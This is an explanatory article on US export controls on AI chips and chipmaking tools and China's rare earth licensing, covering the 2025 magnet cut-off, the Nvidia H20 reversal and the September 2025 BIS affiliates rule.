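# Rare earth leverage against US chip controls and the suspension of November 2025

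## US chip controls and Chinese rare earth licences before 2025

The United States and China each control a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that the other depends on and cannot quickly replace. American firms design the most powerful artificial intelligence chips and, with firms in a few allied countries, build the machines that make them. Chinese firms refine most of the world's rare earths, a family of metals, and make nearly all of the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to keep the best chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and China has responded with export controls on minerals.

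On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklists to firms at least half owned by blacklisted parties. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Busan, South Korea, each government suspended its measure for a year. Over the following months the United States also softened its position on selling AI chips to China. Whether the Chinese threat caused the American retreat is disputed. The answer depends on how the two systems of control work and on what China had tried before 2025.

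### How the US controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls, mostly through licences. A seller must apply for a licence before sending a controlled item to a restricted country or customer, and BIS can refuse. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the basis of the present chip controls, set a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced chips to China.

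Some controls depend on who is buying. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to its security or foreign policy. Selling to a listed organisation can require a licence even when an unlisted organisation in the same country could buy the same goods without one. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

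A listing covers only the parts of a firm and the subsidiaries that BIS has named, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The affiliates rule of September 2025 addressed this weakness. Reorganising can also take part of a firm outside a listing. In November 2020, the listed telecoms company Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

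Other BIS controls depend on the item. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips, and an ordinary export rule would not cover a chip that never passes through the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies US law to a foreign-made item, as if it had been shipped from the United States, if it meets two conditions. The first is that the maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment is itself derived from such technology. The second is that the seller knows the item is bound for a country, customer or use that the rule covers. Advanced chip plants everywhere use American equipment, so almost all advanced chips meet the first condition.

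In 2020 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, covering chips that any firm in the world made for it with American tools. In 2022 it extended the rule to advanced chips for China as a whole, to parts for Chinese supercomputers, and to a broader range of foreign goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The knowledge requirement remains a weakness, because a seller who does not know where its goods end up may not be liable.

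### Three rounds of chip rules

The October 2022 rule controlled advanced chips, the tools for making them and the computers that contain them, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce such chips. At first the chip control applied only to products that combined high processing power with a fast link to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept the processing power but slowed the link. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting A800 and H800 chips exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

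BIS closed that route in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link speed criterion and controlled any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

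Buyers could get around a threshold on single chips by using more of the smaller ones, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 together match one of 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. Sellers could export weaker chips in a lower tier after notifying BIS. This tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

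Nvidia also designed its H20 chip to fit the new limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, and has a density of about 2.9, which puts it below both limits of the lower tier. It has a large amount of fast memory, so it is good at running AI models even though it is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training them. The H20 became a central item in the bargaining of 2025.

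The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. BIS put off rules on rented computing power and asked cloud companies to comment on possible checks on their customers.

The third round, on 2 December 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own chips. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List and created two more foreign direct product rules, this time for chipmaking tools. It claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign tools that contained any American-made circuitry,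 so a single American chip could be enough to bring a South Korean machine under US controls.

Chipmaking tools are arguably the real American chokepoint. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that they are the most decisive leverage the United States has, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied equipment, which China finds unusually hard to copy. But Washington shares control of this chokepoint with allies and had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their controls into line, whereas China controls its rare earth chokepoint alone. Slow rule-making may weaken American leverage further. The Congressional Research Service warns that early signs of a new rule, together with general licences that let some sales continue after it takes effect, may give Chinese firms time to stockpile tools and chips.

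### Rare earths, from ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with similar chemistry. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust but rarely concentrated enough to be worth mining. Magnets account for about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency's overview *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest common magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium and praseodymium, two "light" rare earths. Makers often add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two "heavy" rare earths, so that the magnets keep their strength in hot motors.

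Rare earths are easier to mine than to process. After a mine crushes and concentrates the ore, a refinery has to separate the mixture into individual oxides. This is slow because the elements are chemically similar, so the refinery passes the solution through long chains of tanks, each of which separates the elements only slightly. Other plants then turn the oxides into metal, the metal into alloy powder and the powder into magnets. China's share of world output is larger at the later stages.

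| Stage | China's share of world output | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 69% in 2025 | All rare earths (Johnston) |
| Mining | 60% in 2024 | Magnet rare earths only (IEA) |
| Refining | 91% in 2024 | Magnet rare earths (IEA) |
| Refining | 85% in 2025 | Rare earths, newer estimate (IEA) |
| Magnets | 94% in 2024, about 50% in 2005 | Sintered permanent magnets (IEA) |

The newer refining figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026). The IEA attributes the decline to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, and projects a share of 70 percent by 2035 if planned plants open on time.

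US production shows that mining provides little usable rare earth supply without refining. *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey summary (Johnston, 2026), puts US mine output in 2022 at 42,500 tonnes, second only to China's. That year the country produced just 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals and exported nearly everything else as ore or semi-processed material. Refined output had reached 8,900 tonnes by 2025, but *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the United States still imported all the heavy rare earth compounds and metals it used that year, about 100 tonnes, and that its terbium imports in 2021–24 came entirely from China.

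Some of this advantage comes from geology. The rare earths in China's southern clays are only weakly bound to the clay, which a geologist quoted by S&P Global said makes them much easier to process than hard-rock ores. Experience and equipment probably matter more. S&P Global estimates that a processing industry takes over a decade to develop. The IEA found only one equipment supplier outside China for a process that improves magnet performance, and its prices are reportedly more than ten times higher.

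The leverage is so effective partly because the sums of money are small. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that a tripling of their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 percent. Carmakers could pay that without much trouble, but they cannot build a motor that uses rare earth magnets until the magnets arrive.

### How a Chinese export licence works

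China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issues export control notices and licences under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. When MOFCOM puts a mineral on its control list, each exporter in China must get a licence before customs will release the goods. The application includes the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and documents from the foreign customer stating who will use them and for what. Under regulations in force since December 2024, MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide. A single licence covers one shipment to one end user, while a general licence lets a trusted exporter make repeated shipments for up to three years.

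Licensing lets MOFCOM raise or lower pressure without announcing anything. Under the same published rule, it can process applications slowly, ask for more documents, or approve a carmaker and reject an arms manufacturer. Outsiders who see shipments fall often cannot tell whether the ministry is deliberately holding back licences or is overworked. The applications also show the ministry in detail which foreign factories depend on which Chinese materials.

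### Compellence, deterrence and weaponised interdependence

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence. Deterrence means threatening an opponent to keep it from starting something. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city, but an attack on it would have drawn the United States into war, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Compellence means threatening an opponent to make it reverse or change what it is already doing, as when President Kennedy used a naval blockade and the prospect of air strikes to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962.

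Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence because the opponent has to give way in public, and the side making the threat usually has to set a deadline and start inflicting the harm. Deterrence is harder to study afterwards, because a rule that BIS decided never to write may leave no trace, while a government that withdraws a rule under pressure leaves a dated record.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. They argued that global networks of trade and finance tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can cut rivals off or watch what they do. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. The United States uses its chipmaking technology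 in much the same way through the foreign direct product rule, as China does with refined metals through export licences.

### Mineral leverage from 2010 to December 2024

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the disputed islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China calls the Diaoyu. Later that month traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earth shipments to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September. The evidence for compellence is weaker than the case's frequent use as an example suggests. China denied any embargo and published no order. It was also pressing Japan in other ways, and it had already cut its export quotas for all buyers that summer. Some scholars doubt that there was a targeted embargo.

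The longer-term effects are clearer. China's use of its leverage pushed Japan to reduce its exposure. Japan financed a rival supplier in Australia and helped its manufacturers use fewer rare earths, and the IEA credits those demand policies with a 30 percent fall in Japanese demand from the 2010 level. But the chokepoint remained, and China's share of magnet production was far higher in 2024 than in 2005.

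China's next major move was a formal one. In July 2023 it announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two minor metals used in chips, radar and fibre optics. The requirements took effect on 1 August and applied to every destination. The announcement came days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking tools. If China meant to warn the United States against further controls, the warning failed, because BIS issued its broader chip rule that October. China also banned exports of rare earth processing technology that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The ban put little immediate pressure on other countries but made it harder for them to reduce their dependence on Chinese processing.

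The link to chips became explicit in December 2024. One day after BIS announced its third round, MOFCOM issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". It tightened checks on graphite and prohibited all exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Unlike the 2023 controls, the ban singled out one country. It also threatened legal action against anyone, anywhere, who passed the Chinese materials on to an American buyer, an early Chinese version of the reach that BIS had long claimed for its own rules. (China suspended the mineral ban in November 2025 but kept the bar on military users.)

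The notice cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention chips, but the ban was very probably retaliation. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Bloomberg's *China bans germanium, gallium exports to US in tit-for-tat move* (2024) quoted a ministry spokesperson who accused Washington the same day of having "abused export control measures".

China's December 2024 ban did not visibly compel the United States to change its policy. BIS kept its December rules and in January 2025 issued a still broader rule on chip exports worldwide, which the Trump administration later rescinded for its own reasons. Former US officials have said that the United States, by established practice, refuses to bargain over national security controls, and the record up to this point supports them. China had left rare earths and magnets out of the ban.

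## April to August 2025: the first rare earth cut-off and the return of Nvidia's H20

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of America's trading partners, with a rate of 34 percent for China. Two days later China matched the 34 percent and extended its export controls to rare earths and magnets. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) required exporters to get a licence for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium.

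The notice applied to every destination and took effect immediately. It covered the seven elements as metals, alloys, oxides and compounds. It also covered samarium-cobalt magnets, and the more common neodymium magnets if they contained dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium and praseodymium stayed off the list, but China did not need to list them, because requiring a licence for the small amount of dysprosium or terbium added to a magnet holds up the whole magnet.

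By 11 April each government had raised its new tariff to 125 percent, according to the law firm White & Case. The United States also tightened its chip controls. On 9 April it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The 2023 thresholds were based on processing power, in which the H20 is weak. Nvidia told investors that the new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it can read stored data), the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

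NVIDIA (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban took effect. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

The government said it banned the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China had warned about the chip in January, well before any rare earth notice. On that evidence the ban was an ordinary security control, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account in July.

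### The Geneva truce and the Ascend guidance

The two governments announced a truce in Geneva on 12 May. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side cancelled most of its April tariffs, suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days and kept the remaining 10. China also promised to lift or pause the non-tariff retaliatory measures it had imposed on the United States since 2 April.

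American officials took that promise to include rare earths, though the text did not mention them. White & Case noted that the statement did not specify the measures. Two days later MOFCOM announced 90-day suspensions of its April blacklistings of American companies but left the licensing regime in place. China had an argument for keeping the regime, since the licence requirement applied to every country and so was not obviously a measure against the United States.

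On 13 May, the day after the truce, BIS issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relied on a clause that forbids anyone to buy, use, sell or service an item if they know of a breach of US export rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that its foreign direct product rules probably covered any advanced Chinese chip, so sending the design to the factory, or the finished chips back, had probably required a US licence. Without that licence, anyone who used the chip risked fines or prison. BIS listed three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and exempted people who obtained a chip only to test it.

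BIS's press release had gone further, declaring that using the chips "anywhere in the world" broke US law. The agency soon deleted those words but kept the guidance, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). MOFCOM still accused the United States on 19 May of undermining the Geneva consensus. Two days later, the ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the US measure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A data centre company in a third country could now face US penalties if it used an Ascend chip and Chinese penalties if it refused to.

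### How fast the shortages came

Magnet shipments kept falling after the truce. Adamas Intelligence's *China-US deal* put China's worldwide exports of rare earth magnets in May at 1,238 tonnes, 77 percent below March. The metals data firm SMM (2025) called that the lowest figure in nearly five years. Shipments to the United States fell more steeply, to 46 tonnes in May. Adamas's percentages imply that the country received about 580 tonnes in March and 240 in April.

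Many of the missing magnets did not need a licence. China's customs code for neodymium magnets does not distinguish those with dysprosium or terbium from those without. Under the April notice, customs officers who doubt a declaration may question the exporter and hold the goods until they have an answer. Chinese magnet makers told Adamas that officers were stopping uncontrolled magnets on suspicion.

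China could cut supplies to magnet buyers while it kept exporting other rare earth products. Its total rare earth exports rose 23 percent from April to May, to 5,865 tonnes, the highest monthly figure in a year, according to The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs*.

Factories began to stop production within about eight weeks of the notice. In May Ford temporarily halted production of its Explorer SUV in Chicago because a supplier was short of magnets, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, described supply as "hand-to-mouth". On 3 June the European car suppliers' association CLEPA reported that the restrictions had shut several production lines and plants, and it expected more closures as stocks ran down, according to Fortune (2025). Europe had no part in the tariff dispute, but its firms were affected because the licence requirement applied to exports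 to all countries.

It is hard to say how much of this China intended. MOFCOM's rules allowed it 45 working days, or nine weeks, to answer a request, so it could leave one filed on the first day unanswered until June. Exports had also halved in April, before the Ascend guidance appeared, so the guidance probably did not start the shortage, though it may have removed any reason to hurry. Whatever its intention, China had little incentive to speed up while the shortage was improving its bargaining position. Adamas wrote in late June that another month or two of shortage could strengthen that position substantially.

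### American controls made for trading

In late May the US Commerce Department began imposing export restrictions of its own. BIS used "is-informed" letters, in which it tells a single company that it now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or notifying anyone else. It sent letters dated 23 to 29 May to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which make the electronic design automation software that engineers use to lay out chips. Other restrictions covered hydraulic fluids and ethane, a raw material for plastics. Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025) reported that the department had also suspended licences for nuclear power plant parts and for General Electric's jet engines for the Chinese aircraft maker COMAC.

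Publicly, the department described this as a review of strategically significant exports. The New York Times cited two sources who called it a response to China's mineral restrictions, according to AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025). Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report, said that in some cases the department had acted without telling the other agencies that normally take part in such decisions. The department justified restricting ethane on the grounds that China might use the gas in its programme to share technology between civilian industry and the military. Loaded tankers sat in American ports while exporters applied for permission to sail.

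On 11 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped justifying the restrictions on security grounds. He told CNBC that China had used its magnets and that the United States was strong enough to "annoy you back equally". The next day Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency imposed controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy. He denied approving any to gain leverage in the trade talks. Lutnick's account is easier to believe, because the Commerce Department withdrew most of the known restrictions once magnet shipments resumed.

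Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and two days later MOFCOM announced that it had approved some rare earth applications. Negotiators then met in London on 9 and 10 June. Before the talks, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the plan was for China to promise to release rare earths and for the United States to ease export controls immediately after the handshake. The easing would not cover the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", in which he included the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) has his remarks in full.

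By 26 June, when Lutnick announced that the two sides had signed a framework, the sequence had changed so that China would deliver first and the United States would then remove its countermeasures. MOFCOM committed only to approving applications that met its legal conditions. Adamas took this to mean that MOFCOM would keep refusing buyers in defence and in civilian industries with military uses, such as drones. According to Wccftech, the Wall Street Journal had reported that China was easing its restrictions for only six months.

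On 2 July BIS withdrew its letters to the three software companies and to the ethane exporter Enterprise Products, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). It was unclear at the time whether it had also lifted the aircraft restrictions. Magnet shipments to the United States recovered to about 350 tonnes in June. In July they reached 619 tonnes, 4.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025). European suppliers still complained of inconsistent approvals.

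The United States regained the rare earth supply it had in March by giving up restrictions that were less than six weeks old. The concession was limited because the chip controls from 2022, 2023 and 2024 had not changed.

### The H20 comes back

On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of export licences. The next day Lutnick linked the decision to rare earths. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2025). Bessent, asked why the administration had changed its mind, called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also described the sales as part of the overall trade negotiation.

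But a month earlier, on 11 June, Bessent had told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening controls. On 12 June, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer denied that the London talks had produced any concession on AI chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*. Bloomberg's sources also said that Nvidia's chips had not been up for negotiation in London.

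Officials' opinion of the H20 fell as quickly, although the chip's specifications had not changed. Bessent called it "very upper-end" in June, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated" in July, and Trump called it "obsolete" in August.

Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, raised the contradiction with Lutnick in a letter of 27 July (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They argued that the administration had either misled Congress in April about the reason for the ban or was misleading it now. They also cited a New York Times report that Trump had decided to lift the restrictions by the end of an hour-long White House meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The meeting took place days before Nvidia's announcement.

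Huang argued that China should stay dependent on American chips, and the administration largely adopted his argument. Developers who build on Nvidia hardware learn its software and write their own programs for it, which makes it hard to switch suppliers. If they could not buy Nvidia's chips, they would buy Huawei's, and the revenue would help Huawei improve its products and sell them abroad. Fortune reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent warned of a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure in other countries. He added that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. If so, withholding the H20 would reduce Nvidia's sales and achieve little.

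John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disagreed. His committee's investigation had found that the H20 played a significant part in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). A chip can keep developers loyal and also help them build better models, so both claims can be true. The policy depends on which effect is larger, and neither side offered a measurement. The dependence argument also does little to explain the timing, because the government could have made it just as easily in April, when it imposed the ban.

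The remaining explanations are the magnet deal and Nvidia's lobbying. If the H20 was part of the June bargain, Hassett, Bessent and Greer all misdescribed it in the same week. They had a reason to, because Congress was asking questions. But officials also had a reason to exaggerate the connection in July, since trading a chip for magnets sounds better than dropping a security control at the request of the chip's maker.

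The sequence of events favours lobbying as the explanation for the H20 reversal. BIS had already withdrawn its software and ethane restrictions, and magnets were already arriving, before anyone announced the reversal. The licences came only in August, two days after Huang had met Trump again, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce (2025). If the US had owed China these sales under the June deal, it would have had less reason to hold the licences back for weeks and then charge Nvidia for them.

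Chinese pressure probably still mattered. Fortune wrote that it had likely played a role, and by July the administration had been treating export controls as something to trade for two months. The shortage seems to have made the H20 ban negotiable, but Huang's visit more likely explains why the ban ended when it did. Lutnick's and Bessent's remarks are weaker evidence of a bargain than they first appear, though they had consequences because two cabinet members made them publicly.

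### A price for licences and a pause on new rules

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. According to Fortune, he told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent and that Huang had negotiated him down. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

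Bessent defended the deal two days later, arguing that the H20 raised no national security issue and suggesting that the revenue share might become a model for other deals, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. His security argument was hard to reconcile with the April warning about supercomputers. Trump also said he was open to selling China a more advanced Nvidia chip, according to Trivium China's *Trump makes chip export controls negotiable* (2025). The case for controlling that chip was stronger than for the H20.

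Meanwhile, the administration had reportedly stopped writing new controls. The Financial Times reported on 28 July that officials had told BIS in recent months to avoid tough moves on China, citing eight people, including current and former officials. OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China* summarized the report as saying that the administration wanted to protect the trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China*, citing the same report, added that the administration feared China would restrict rare earths and magnets again. BusinessWorld's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to it.

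The history of the affiliates rule supports the report. By June the administration had drafted the rule, which targeted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Bloomberg reported that officials were already debating how to time it so that it would not disrupt the talks. BIS did not issue it until 29 September.

If the Financial Times was right, the freeze on new controls matters more to the wider contest than the return of the H20. Allowing H20 sales again only reversed a restriction imposed in April. A freeze would mean that the threat of another cut-off was keeping BIS from issuing new controls, which is deterrence in Schelling's sense, and this time people inside the government described it. It is unclear from their accounts, however, how much the fear of losing magnets mattered compared with Trump's wish for a summit, and he might have held BIS back for the summit alone.

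### What the two governments learned

China learned that a licence requirement could stop foreign assembly lines in about two months, and that it could restore supply while keeping the April licensing regime in force. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote in July that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of trade, and had finally succeeded.

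China's gains were narrower than Padilla's remark suggests. Everything the United States withdrew between June and August dated from April or later, and the main chip and toolmaking controls were unchanged since the start of the year. H20 sales resumed on slightly tighter terms than before, since Nvidia now needed a licence and had to share its revenue. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that restricting rare earth exports worked against new American measures, but this round gave no evidence that it would work against older ones.

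American officials could interpret the same months in two ways. The favourable interpretation was that retaliation had worked. China slowed magnet exports, the United States cut off sales of design software and jet engines, and within weeks China was approving export licences. Bloomberg's sources said the administration was ready to tighten controls on jet engine parts, or to target Huawei again, if rare earth shipments stopped. On this view, the United States could issue a new control, withstand China's protest and then negotiate.

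The other reading was that the United States had run short first and had no quick remedy. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks complained that a known weakness in the defence supply chain had caught the administration by surprise. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, objected that the government had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that China and others would keep pushing. He took no view on whether the May restrictions were needed for security. Padilla expected allies to wonder why they should restrict exports of their own chipmaking tools if Washington might trade its restrictions away. Such doubts would weaken the American chokepoint in particular, because it depends on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

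The next round of talks, in Stockholm in late July, settled none of this. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the tariff truce by 90 days, from 12 August to 10 November, and repeated China's Geneva promise about non-tariff countermeasures in almost the same words.

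## September and October 2025: the 50 percent affiliates rule and China's October rules

The next round of talks, in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, seemed to go better. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that both sides claimed some progress. Bessent appeared to have promised that the United States would not add technology restrictions, though it would not lift existing ones. On 29 September, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which took effect immediately.

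### How the affiliates rule worked

Before the rule, a listing did not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, or a branch in another country, unless BIS had also named it. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the rule as published in the Federal Register, gives the example of a listed Chinese firm with a sales office in Malaysia. Under the old standard, the listing did not cover that office unless the seller had information that the goods were meant for the parent in China.

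A blacklisted firm could therefore register a new company and keep buying in its name until BIS noticed. By The Wire China's count, BIS had listed more than 140 Huawei subsidiaries since 2019, but a later Wire China article reported that 131 others were still outside the restrictions in summer 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) presented the new rule as closing "a significant loophole".

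The rule treats a foreign company as if it were listed once listed parties own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their stakes together. Suppose two unrelated listed Chinese firms hold 30 percent and 25 percent of a chip packaging company, and unlisted investors hold the rest. The listed firms together own 55 percent, so an exporter needs a licence to sell to the packaging company whenever it would need one to sell to them. If BIS treats one owner more strictly than the other, the stricter treatment applies, even if that owner has the smaller stake.

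A company whose only listed shareholder owns 49 percent stays outside the rule, even if that shareholder runs it in practice, because BIS counts ownership and not control. The stake is a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that an exporter has to look into before shipping. A second listed shareholder with 1 percent would raise the total to 50 percent and bring the company under the rule.

Restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If the packaging company in the first example owns half of another firm, that firm comes under the rule too. BIS treats the packaging company as a listed party in its own right, so it does not multiply the stakes, which would give only 27.5 percent (half of 55). Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson (2025), in *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, compare this to a light switch, because a company is either fully restricted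 or not restricted at all, and that status determines how its own holdings count.

How BIS counts indirect ownership could decide whether the rule covers UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking. The listed chipmaker SMIC owned 49.5 percent of UNIC. Another large shareholder was Tsinghua Unigroup, and a listed investment firm, Wise Road Capital, held 12.6 percent of Unigroup. Before BIS published the rule, The Wire China included Wise Road's indirect share and calculated a total of 55.7 percent, which would put UNIC over the threshold. The US Treasury, which has long applied a 50 percent rule to its own sanctions, would not count Wise Road's share because Wise Road owns less than half of Unigroup. The law firm Davis Polk thought BIS would probably use the Treasury's method. On those figures, UNIC would stay at 49.5 percent and raise only a red flag.

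The rule covered owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, which names foreign military buyers and their suppliers, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned parties. From the Treasury's list, it covered only those sanctioned under certain programmes, such as those on Russia, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names firms whose use of American goods it has been unable to check, and people under orders denying them export privileges. It also left out companies in the United States owned by listed parties.

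### The duty to investigate

Before the affiliates rule, exporters compared a customer's name with a government list. The rule also required them to find out who owned the customer, and who owned those owners. An exporter that knew of any listed shareholder had to establish the size of the stake. If it could not, it had to apply for a licence, unless one of a few exceptions applied. Liability was strict, so BIS could penalise an exporter that unknowingly sold to a covered company, although ignorance could reduce the penalty.

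BIS argued that most exporters should already have been doing this work to comply with the Treasury's rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry, replied that the two rules cover very different trade. The Treasury's rule mostly governs what Americans do. The BIS rule applies to the goods themselves, so it could bind a foreign distributor reselling an American part to a foreign factory. The association added that commercial databases disagreed about who owned what, and that authorities in some countries might treat research into a company's ownership as espionage.

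The association's larger objection was that the rule would mostly catch ordinary goods. A listing can require a licence for products that BIS otherwise barely controls, and foreign competitors sell many of the same products. Customers with complicated ownership might stop buying American parts to avoid the paperwork. This is a fair criticism of the rule's breadth. The association suggested applying the rule only where BIS had evidence that a listed firm was diverting goods to its affiliates or posed a significant risk of doing so. BIS would then have had to build a case against each listed firm before applying the rule to its subsidiaries.

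For about 60 days, BIS allowed sales to affected companies in allied countries, and to joint ventures with American or allied partners in most other places. (The rule's preamble gives the last day as 28 November, but the regulation itself gives 1 December.) BIS could also exempt individual affiliates on request, but it had exempted none when the rule came out. Other companies had to apply for licences. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* noted that BIS would not process applications again until the government reopened after its October shutdown, and the chip association complained that BIS had been slow even before the shutdown.

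### How many firms it reached

Nobody has a reliable count of the companies that came under the rule. The data company WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The larger figure included companies that had closed or lost their registration, so it overstates the number that could buy anything. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the companies on the Entity List had an active subsidiary above the threshold.

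Another data company, Kharon, started from the 3,396 parties on the whole Entity List and expected many thousands of additions, hundreds of them in places such as the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated "thousands – and possibly tens of thousands". WireScreen and Kharon both sell ownership screening, so they had a commercial reason to publicise large numbers, but the trade association does not sell it and its range is similar.

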